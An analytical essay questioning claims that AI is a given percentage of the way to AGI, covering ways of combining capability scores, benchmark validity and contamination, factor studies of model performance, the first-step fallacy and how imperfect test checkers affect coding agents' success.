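Brockman gave the distance to AGI as a percentage around the start of April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz for the Big Technology podcast. Kantrowitz asked whether he agreed with Huang that AGI had already arrived. Brockman replied that many people would say so, but that the technology was "very jagged", superhuman at writing code and still poor at some very basic tasks. He said that where to draw the line was, for the moment, more of a "vibe" than science. When Kantrowitz took this to mean that OpenAI wasn't there yet, Brockman said, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

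He was using a personal definition, which he described only roughly. He expected that within a couple of years AI would still be jagged but would be able to do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer".

Brockman soon settled on 80%. Sequoia Capital's *Greg Brockman* (2026), which describes his talk at the investment firm's conference in April, includes his belief that "we're 80% of the way to AGI". He said the same in court in May, when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him in the case Musk had brought. Lopatto (2026), who was live-blogging the trial and found the answer laughable, quotes his explanation that the models were "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world". He added that society was still working out how to integrate them. According to The Information, the judge had told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", and the trial mostly avoided direct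 discussion of AGI.

The missing fifth therefore changed between April and May. In April Brockman mentioned basic tasks that AI still struggled with, a problem OpenAI could fix by building a better model. In May he mentioned connections to the world, and a hospital could supply some of those by giving an existing model access to its records.

By late August, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also put the company 80% of the way to AGI, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's claims. On 3 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman thought Astra qualified as AGI. If Chen and Brockman were using the same scale, OpenAI made no progress between May and August, then covered the last 20% in a few weeks at most. More likely, they weren't using a scale at all. TMTPost objects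 that nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator.

### A percentage of what?

Several other 80% figures circulated at the same time. Brockman told Kantrowitz that new models at the end of 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. Sequoia Capital's description gives the 20% and 80% as shares of your code, in the same sentence as the figure of 80% of the way to AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) adds a claim about OpenAI's own code and rightly keeps it separate from the AGI estimate. A machine could do 80% of a programmer's current work whether it was far from AGI or close to it.

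"80% of the way" could mean a share of the tasks an AGI would do, of the abilities it would have, of the research needed to build it, or of the time that building it will take. Suppose human intelligence consists of ten abilities, and a system matches people on all of them except storing new memories and adapting when the rules change. Many ordinary tasks need one of those two. They are also hard to build, but the field has grown so much that it will get through the remaining research quickly. With invented figures, the same system is then at four different distances from AGI:

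| Share of | So far | Total | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Computer tasks | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Research effort, in working years | 60,000 | 200,000 | 30% |
| Time since research began, in years | 70 | 75 | 93% |

Nobody can measure the bottom two rows before AGI exists, because part of each total lies in the future. Someone who says 30% of the research is done is forecasting how much remains. However, evaluators could measure the shares of abilities and tasks today if they agreed on a list.

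Brockman's remark about using a computer suggests that he was thinking of tasks. Even if he was, the percentage depends on what share of tasks "almost any" covers. If it means 95%, a system that can do 76% of tasks is 80% of the way to AGI. If it means 99%, the same system is 77% of the way.

Even an accurate figure for the share of tasks a model can do might not measure its distance from AGI. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) discusses Brockman's estimate alongside a lecture Marcus gave the previous October. Marcus thinks language models have a structural problem, because they often fail on things unlike their training data. He also thinks the human mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model has only one way of working. If he is right, a language model could do 80% of the tasks on a list and never do the rest, however much its developers improved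 it. Marcus may be wrong about language models, but we can't tell from the share of tasks they can do now.

### Requirements for a meaningful percentage

A runner who has covered 33.8 of a marathon's 42.2 kilometres is 80% of the way to the finish. That figure is exact because the finish line is fixed, every kilometre is the same length, and the kilometres add up to the distance covered. But the runner may not have done 80% of the work, and may not finish.

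To say the same about AGI, one would need:

- a fixed endpoint
- a list of the parts that make up the distance
- a weight for each part
- units that are worth the same wherever they occur
- a rule for combining the parts into a total

Brockman's figure came with a rough endpoint, but no list of abilities, no weights and no rule for combining them. The AGI score has all four, which makes it a much more serious attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues admit, though, that their equal weights are "one of many possible configurations" and that different graders could give different scores.

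The requirement for equal units is the hardest to meet. One of the 100 points is for quick control of a pointer, and a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Another point is for adapting to unstated rules. By this score, gaining either point brings a system 1% closer to AGI, though hardly anyone would think the two abilities are equal steps toward general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that they are. The value of a point follows from how they divided each ability.

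Companies could meet the requirements more easily if they claimed less. TMTPost suggests that OpenAI should show, by the end of 2026, an internal system that clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently sampled set of economically valuable tasks. Otherwise, it argues, the 80% was only marketing. Such a test would produce a percentage that outsiders could check, if they agreed on how to count the tasks. But it would be a percentage of those tasks, and calling it a percentage of the way to AGI would require a further argument.

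### One profile, several totals

GPT-5's overall percentage depends heavily on the weights and the rule used to combine its ten published scores. Those scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, where the 0% is for long-term memory storage. Averaging them with equal weights gives 57%, while taking the minimum gives 0%.

Someone who thinks AI mainly needs to learn on the job might give memory storage 30% of the weight and shrink the others in proportion. GPT-5 would then score about 44, which is 70% of its 63.3 average on the other nine abilities. Someone who thinks speed depends on hardware might drop it and average the remaining nine, which would give the same model a score of 60.

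An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, whatever the weights. If memory storage had 30% of the weight, a system that was perfect at everything else but could store nothing would still score 70%. The degree to which a total allows such trade-offs is called its compensability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an AGI score should let strong abilities offset weak ones much less than an average does. Human abilities depend on one another (reasoning, for example, relies on working memory), and the weakest component often limits a complex engineered system. A high average is therefore not enough for general intelligence, which should require adequate performance at everything essential.

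His remedy is a family of averages called generalized means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

One raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then reverses the first step by raising that average to the power 1/p. The number p controls compensability. A system with only two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, shows the effect:

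| Value of p | Name | How it works | Result for 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by how many there are | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the root | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Average the reciprocals and invert the result | 18 |
| Toward −∞ | Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10 |

The formula would require dividing by zero at p = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as p gets close to 0. A system with two scores of 50 would get 50 in every row. The more uneven the scores, the faster the result falls as p decreases.

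### What to do about a zero

A strict geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would put it 0% of the way to AGI. A system with the same zero but perfect scores on the other nine abilities would also be at 0%. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a very small number, which he describes as the least competence that a test could detect.

The choice of that number matters enormously. The product of the other nine scores, raised to the power of one-tenth, is about 38.6. To get the geometric mean, one multiplies this by the tenth root of whatever stands in for the zero:

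- with 0.000001, the tenth root is 0.251 and the geometric mean is about 10
- with 0.0001, the tenth root is 0.398 and the geometric mean is about 15
- with 1, the tenth root is 1 and the geometric mean is about 39

All three stand-ins are tiny on a scale of 0 to 100. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage in whole points out of 10, so the smallest step on their test is worth 10 on this scale, and nothing in their results could justify choosing one stand-in over another. But depending on the choice, GPT-5 appears to be anywhere from a tenth to more than a third of the way to AGI.

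Fourati, for example, reports a geometric mean of 16 for a slightly earlier version of GPT-5's profile, which averaged 58. That result fits a stand-in of 0.0001 for a zero score, but he states a stand-in of 0.000001. This would give about 10 if the scores run from 0 to 100, as they do in his main formula. The mismatch seems to arise because his appendix uses scores from 0 to 1, where 0.000001 is equivalent to 0.0001 on the larger scale. A small ambiguity about units can therefore change the result by more than a third.

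More fundamentally, a geometric mean requires a true zero, a score that means no ability at all. The Celsius scale lacks one because 0°C doesn't mean no heat, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and multiplying Celsius temperatures together makes no sense. Similarly, a zero on the AGI score can simply mean that a system fell short of a pass mark, as with the visual reasoning tests.

### Averaging over the rules

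Fourati finds no single value of p satisfactory. An ordinary average hides a complete failure, while a minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves. He therefore averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of results plotted against p, divided by its width. GPT-4 gets 7% by this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 27%. GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 58%.

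The area score for the later profile, which averages 57, is about 23%. The table also shows the effect of the value substituted for zero.

| Measure | Stand-in of 0.000001 | Stand-in of 0.0001 | Stand-in of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 15 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Area score | 23 | 23 | 36 |

The area score depends less on the choice of stand-in than the geometric mean does. It hardly changes between the two smallest stand-ins, but it is much higher with a stand-in of 1.

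The score also depends on the range of p. For any system with a zero, nearly all of the negative half of the range contributes almost nothing, so including it roughly halves the score. Averaging only from 0 to 1, with 0.0001 standing in for zero, would give GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 because it penalizes weaknesses without letting them cancel everything else. That choice is sensible, but several other ranges would be too.

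He also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. With the later profile, this raises the ordinary average only from 57 to 60, but the area score from 23% to about 54%. If memory is the bottleneck, as in the renovation example, a large jump may be right. But the whole jump comes from a change in one ability, and the score is most sensitive just above zero, where the test is coarsest.

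The measure can also produce odd rankings. A system that was perfect at nine abilities and had no memory storage would get about 38% if 0.0001 stood in for its zero. A system that scored 40 on everything would rank higher, at 40%. That ranking might be correct for managing a building project that lasts for months, but it makes no sense for checking a proof or translating a contract in one sitting.

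Strict rules also give different results depending on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applies geometric means to the narrower skills within each of the ten scores, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, or to about 5 if each narrow skill counts equally, and its hearing score falls from 60 to nearly zero. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic, but one could equally conclude that the rule is too harsh at this level. The AGI score divides hearing into five narrow skills, including musical judgment. A person who was perfect at the other four but could not tell which of two notes was higher would score about 6 out of 100 for hearing if the five skills counted equally, even though they could follow a conversation perfectly well.

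As further support, Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a puzzle score depends on how hard the makers chose to make the puzzles. If they had included more easy ones, the same model would have scored higher and the match would have disappeared.

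He writes that no single number, including his own area score, can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends publishing the ordinary average beside the stricter measures. A large gap between them is at least a warning that a system's abilities are uneven.

### Why publish a total at all?

Totals are useful for comparing many things quickly. A decathlon combines ten events into a single score using an agreed table of points, which is useful even though nobody can prove that a good long jump is worth a certain number of seconds in the 1,500 metres. The score ranks athletes, but it isn't a percentage of complete athleticism. An AGI score could likewise be a convention for ranking systems and tracking them from year to year.

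GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no reasonable way of combining the scores would put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the improvement depends on the weights and the rule used to combine them. The average rises from 27% to 57%, which would put GPT-5 30 percentage points closer to AGI. With 30% of the weight on memory storage, the total rises from 21% to 44%, a gain of 23 points. If a new system gained in vision but lost in reasoning, the weights and the rule could even determine whether its total rose or fell.

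Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which they say would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison fits badly with a score calculated by addition, because high scores for other abilities can make up for a zero in one.

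But neither addition nor a strict rule suits every purpose, because how far one ability can replace another depends on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers who make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by feeding it huge amounts of text at once, such as all the code in a large program. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can create a brittle illusion of general ability. This one is expensive, and they argue that it fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. On a task that takes an hour, though, it may work so well that the missing memory makes no difference. An ordinary average might then describe the system fairly for short tasks, while something close to a minimum might be better for long ones, so no single value of p would suit both.

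Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and the best reason to do so is that users need different abilities. A law firm that wants a system to handle a case for six months can rule out GPT-5 by its memory storage score, while a publisher that wants a manuscript proofread need only check the scores for reading and writing. Each can also calculate a total with weights that suit its own work. Neither could do this from GPT-5's total of 57% alone, because a system that scored 57% on every ability would have the same total.

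A profile also has limits, because someone still has to choose the ten abilities and each score is itself a total. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning, for example, combines full marks for deduction and planning with zero for adaptation. Readers also need the narrower scores to tell whether the model can cope when the rules change.

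## Is progress on particular tasks progress toward general intelligence?

A score shows how much a system can do today. Anyone who treats a rising score as movement toward AGI also needs a reason to think that such improvements lead there. The usual reasoning, which one can call the incremental argument, has four premises:

1. AI systems are improving at many different tasks.
2. Those tasks draw on a common capacity, and scores rise because that capacity is growing.
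3. That capacity is what AGI needs.
4. AGI needs nothing further, so continuing in the same way will eventually produce it.

Improving a capacity that AGI needs would be progress even if AGI also needed something else, just as building a good engine is progress toward a car. But someone who only improves the engine will never have a car. Anyone who concludes that continuing to improve that capacity will produce AGI has to claim that AGI needs nothing else.

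### Do rising scores mean growing abilities?

Benchmark scores have risen, but the argument holds only if the abilities behind them have risen too. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers often treat the two as the same, for example by crediting a model with mathematical reasoning because it does well on a set of mathematics problems. Whether they are right depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test, for instance, would have poor construct validity as a test of literary talent, even if its answer key had no errors.

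One threat to construct validity is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This can easily happen because most benchmarks are public and language models train on huge amounts of internet text. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 published arithmetic problems, but only 65 after someone changes the names and numbers. It had probably memorized many of the answers instead of working them out. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or just changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically.

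Kearns also suggests that many flawed benchmarks can together give a reliable estimate of an ability, because their errors average out. That should work for mistakes in answer keys, because those mistakes are largely unrelated. It works less well for contamination, because the same collection of web pages may contain the answers to dozens of tests, and each of those errors raises the score.

A benchmark's name can also mislead people about what it measures. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", on which machines had outscored people. Headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only very limited versions of reading and language understanding, and machines could often find the right answer from statistical patterns in the questions without understanding the text.

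These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they can't explain all of the improvement. Current models are far better than those of 2021 at tasks such as summarizing a newly written report, where contamination doesn't help.

### One component behind many scores

If the tasks draw on a common capacity, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Several groups besides Krakauer have checked this by treating models like people taking a battery of tests.

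In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared language models' scores on 12 tests. The final version uses results from March 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591, because many were near-copies of one another. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73 (a correlation of 1 would mean that either score perfectly predicted the other). The average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

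In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many tests of AI safety mostly measure general capability. To check this, they first needed a measure of general capability. They used the first principal component of models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which is the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

Two more recent analyses also found one dominant component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses an index of 39 benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models.

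| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues, models trained only to predict text | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those of the 39 created in 2023 or later | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |

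The percentages depend on which tests the researchers included. If ten tests all ask about school subjects, one component will explain nearly all the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability and suspected that this had inflated their figure. Their three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Epoch AI's lower figure comes from a much more varied set of tests, including some that involve watching videos, playing games and operating a computer.

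Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but also links between particular tests that this factor couldn't explain. For example, scores on a general-knowledge test and a set of mathematical word problems were more closely correlated than expected, probably because both contain mathematics. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough of intelligence.

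Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025.

### Could computing power explain the correlations?

Children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have bigger feet and have had longer to learn words. Among children of the same age, the correlation mostly disappears. Something similar could be happening with AI models. Later models tend to be better at everything, as Krakauer noted, and one likely reason is that they are usually larger and have had more training.

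Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes instead that size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect scores. This approach needed no dominant factor when fitted to a large public collection of results, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on a few weighted totals of models' existing scores.

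Other results also suggest that scale matters. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, correlated about equally with the amount of computing used in training (0.80) and with their measure of general capability (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Krakauer found a much lower correlation, 0.04, between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though few models had scores on both.

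A standard formula estimates how much correlation would remain among models of equal scale. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of s with scale, the remainder is:

(r − s²) ÷ (1 − s²)

For two tests that correlate at 0.73, as the average pair did in Ilić and Gignac's study, the results are:

| Each test's correlation with scale | Correlation left at equal scale |
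|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 |

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network. By that measure, size explains only a small part of the pattern, but parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much text a model trained on. If the typical benchmark follows total computing as closely as MT-Bench does, scale could explain most of the pattern.

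Even then, the tasks might share a common capacity. More training makes models better, but it might do so either by strengthening one capacity that every task uses or by teaching thousands of separate skills at once. Both would produce the same correlations, so analyzing existing scores can't show which explanation is right.

### What would separate one capacity from many skills?

Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can only improve a single underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

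Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A later improvement in mathematics wouldn't settle the question, since Anthropic might have started working on mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training material is somewhat stronger evidence, but Epoch AI points out that such training might also improve skills it didn't target.

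Better evidence would come from experiments that change one thing and watch what happens to the rest.

| Experiment | If there is one shared capacity | If there are many separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Give copies of one model extra training in different subjects, then test them all on a subject that none of them studied | The copies improve on the new subject | They stay about the same |
| Compare models of the same age, size and amount of training | Those better at one task are usually better at others | Most correlations disappear |
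| Remove the training material for one skill and replace it with material on other subjects | The model still does fairly well at that skill | The skill largely disappears |
| Write an unusual test that no model has trained for | Generally strong models do best | General strength is a poor guide |

The last of these is close to a test that Epoch AI proposes. It is hard to carry out because people outside a company don't know what its models were trained on. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known tests are a biased sample. The extra-training experiment avoids these problems if the researchers control all the training material. They would also need to give a comparison copy of the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, in case any extra training helps.

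Intelligence may well consist of a few broad capacities, rather than a single general one or thousands of narrow ones. Training in mathematics, for example, might help with physics and programming but do nothing for recognizing objects in photographs.

In the contingent world, developers could keep raising every score as long as they could afford the data and computing, but every percentage point, as Epoch AI puts it, "must be paid for". A company might eventually build a system this way that can do most paid work, which would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The system would still not meet Chollet's definition, because it would struggle with any task it hadn't been trained for.

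### Is it the capacity that AGI needs?

A student who revises hard for every exam will do well in all of them but may still be bad at solving a new kind of problem. Ilić and Gignac think language models could be similar. They call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a trait inferred from benchmark scores is a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

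Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests to look for abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss: Raven's matrices, a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting task with an unstated rule that keeps changing. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmark performance. The correlation was only 0.09 for the picture version of Raven's matrices alone, but with so few models, that low figure could easily be due to chance.

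They also found that models generally did better on a text version of the puzzles than on the picture version, while people did worse. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but a group of nine people solved only about 44% of a text version. A test that measures reasoning in people may therefore measure something else in a model, such as how well it reads a picture. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes a related objection to putting people and AI on a single scale, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models.

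AI researchers have previously misjudged which tests matter, and this has led to a long argument about "moving the goalposts". Enthusiasts complain that sceptics say a task requires intelligence and then, once a machine does the task, say it never did. If sceptics always did this, no achievement could change their minds.

The sceptics' best answer is that chess and Go were poor proxies for general intelligence, and that people learned this by building machines that could play them. A program can win at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Chess had looked like a good test because the people who excel at it usually have to concentrate, plan and study for years. Epoch AI notes that AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, but that asking it to do anything else made no sense.

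Mitchell attributes the mistake to a pattern that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky summed up as "easy things are hard". People recognize objects and walk through crowds without effort, so they don't notice how complicated these tasks are, but they notice the difficulty of chess because they have to work at it. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. Mitchell also cites Marcus's suggestion that charades would be much harder for a machine than Go, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

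Sceptics were right to give up chess as a test, because chess programs could only play chess. That objection is weaker against a language model, since a model that solves mathematics problems can also write a letter or plan a trip. Critics need to show instead that a particular success came from memorized answers or some other shortcut.

It also helps to choose the test beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers a new IQ test written by experts, with no chance to prepare. Ilić and Gignac think one could argue that modern language models have met this challenge to some extent, though they note that AI still makes mistakes most people would avoid.

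Enthusiasts also change the criteria for success. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify, and a company can likewise choose an easier definition of AGI so that its existing systems qualify.

### The first-step fallacy

Even if the improvements are real and come from one capacity that AGI needs, AGI might also need something else. The first-step fallacy is inferring from an early success that continuing the same way will reach the final goal.

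Mitchell traces the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took it up, and in a 2012 paper he described the belief that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement counts as progress. He quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". The monkey got a few metres closer, but climbing taller trees would never get it there. Mitchell found that Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 had each been described in the same way, as a step toward something far more general.

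Bar-Hillel had seen this kind of optimism in machine translation, where rapid early progress convinced many researchers that a complete system was close. Asia Times (2020) reproduces his most famous counterexample, in which a boy called John finds the toy box he was looking for: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar can't determine which meaning is correct. Bar-Hillel thought researchers should settle for partly automatic translation.

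In December 2020 the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a more detailed version of the Moon comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He likened early AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made aeroplanes possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have effects on a similar scale. But no aeroplane will reach the Moon, however much engineers improve it, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles. Brooks thought human-level intelligence would likewise need a new invention, and that improving the basic design of current AI would not produce it, even in 100 years.

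Brooks admitted that he held this belief before he looked for an analogy to fit it. We understand air, gravity and engines well enough to know that aeroplanes can't reach the Moon, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to say whether current AI is more like an aeroplane or an early rocket. The analogy shows that progress can stop short of a goal, but not that AI's progress will.

Another difference, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, is that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there may be many useful and interesting systems between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances found in living things, but chemists gradually learned to make more of them. Researchers might still be drawn to useful systems that don't lead to human-level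 AI, which the reader called "longer ladders", but some intermediate systems might turn out to be parts of it.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, which replaces the monkey's tree with Mount Everest, describes an opposite mistake. Someone can work directly on the main problem and make no progress, when working on related problems would have shown what the main one required.

### What happened to the earlier obstacles?

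People who expect AI to keep improving have a strong reply to the charge that they are committing the first-step fallacy. Critics have repeatedly said that more work of the same kind would never overcome a particular obstacle, and AI has then overcome it.

Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle to progress in AI had always been common sense, everyday knowledge such as the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. Winogrande, a benchmark that Ilić and Gignac used, tests for such knowledge. In one question, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model must say whether the garage or the backyard is small. The median score among the 591 models was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones are much better.

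Conversation is an even clearer case. In 2021 Mitchell listed it among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In May 2025 Brooks granted that language models produce far better and more humanlike language than any chatbot of the previous sixty years, as quoted in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*. Some of Dreyfus's objections from the 1960s also look odd now. Papert's hostile review, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), attributes to him the claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since learned to play it.

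But "continuing" may not be what overcame these obstacles. Many researchers of the 1960s wrote rules and logic by hand. By the 1980s that approach had produced expert systems, which often failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and it never led to open conversation. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were largely right about the programs they criticized.

Today's language models come from a different line of work, neural networks, which goes back to the perceptron, a machine from 1958. That line also needed more than continued effort. Mitchell credits its revival around 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel computing and new training methods. In 2017, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind practically all current language models. Kearns notes that they proposed it specifically for machine translation, the field in which Bar-Hillel had given his warning. The computing used to train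 leading models, which had been growing tenfold every five years, began growing tenfold about every 14 months.

So work on one narrow task turned out to be a step toward much more general systems, while equally impressive work on chess did not. Kearns says that nobody foresaw how far the transformer would go. This is as much a reason to doubt Bar-Hillel's followers when they dismiss a narrow success as it is to doubt enthusiasts who are sure that the latest success is the one that matters.

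The reply is stronger for the period since 2017. Conversation, much of common sense and a good deal of mathematics came from larger transformers with better training, and didn't require an invention as different as the rocket was from the aeroplane. Still, Brooks's prediction was about human-level intelligence, so good conversation doesn't refute it.

Models have also overcome some obstacles only in part. In the box-searching game that Haznitrama and colleagues used, a player must avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. People given a record of their moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. Several models from 2025 scored close to zero on the hard picture version, although they had the same record. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have, but GPT-5's improvement suggests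 that its main trouble was reading the picture. If so, the weakness is in vision, which developers are already improving.

After so many failed predictions, critics who name a new obstacle deserve less trust than they did in 1960. But the obstacles overcome so far may have been the easier ones, as Bar-Hillel thought the early successes in translation were. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the AGI score more than doubled, but progress on other tasks did not raise the score for long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero.

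## What does writing, running and correcting code show?

Programming is probably the AI success that people cite most often as a step toward AGI. AI systems now do a great deal of it, and much like human programmers, they try something, see whether it works and try again. Their success is therefore partly due to the feedback that shows when an attempt has failed.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to write a program that calculates a person's age from their date of birth, and supplies three tests. Each test gives a date of birth and the person's correct age on 1 June 2026.

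1. The model drafts a program that subtracts the year of birth from 2026.
2. The harness runs the program on the tests. For someone born on 10 December 1990 it gives 36, but the right answer is 35.
3. The model reads this result and works out that the birthday hasn't happened yet this year.
4. The model revises the program to compare months. Someone born on 20 June 1990 still comes out a year too old, so the model makes the program compare days as well.
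5. All three tests pass, and the agent stops.

The model wrote every line of the program and diagnosed both faults. The three tests, which served as the checker, exposed the faults, supplied the right answers and determined when to stop. Whoever wrote the tests decided what counted as success. None of the tests covers a person born on 29 February, who in a non-leap year legally turns a year older on 28 February in some countries and on 1 March in others. The program has to use one of these dates, and passing the tests is no evidence that it uses the right one.

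### How much does the checker add?

Let p be the chance that a single draft is right. If the drafts are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. With a checker that never makes mistakes, the agent therefore succeeds within k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 10%, this gives 41% after 5 tries, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. If the model had to submit one of its 20 drafts untested, it would still be right only 10% of the time. The other 78 percentage points come from being able to recognize a correct draft. Checking helps little when p is very small. If p were one in a million, 20 tries would succeed about 0.002% of the time.

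Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the tests pass every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. At f = 5%, the tests pass all 100 right drafts and 45 wrong ones, so 100 out of 145 accepted drafts are right, or 69%. In general, an accepted answer is right with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong answers that pass (f) | Agent finds an answer that passes within 20 tries | An accepted answer is right | Agent ends with a right answer |
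|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 5% | 96% | 69% | 66% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 36% | 36% |

The second formula doesn't include k, the number of tries, so allowing more tries makes the agent more likely to hand over a result without making that result more likely to be right. With the worst checker in the table, the agent nearly always hands over a result, and it is usually wrong.

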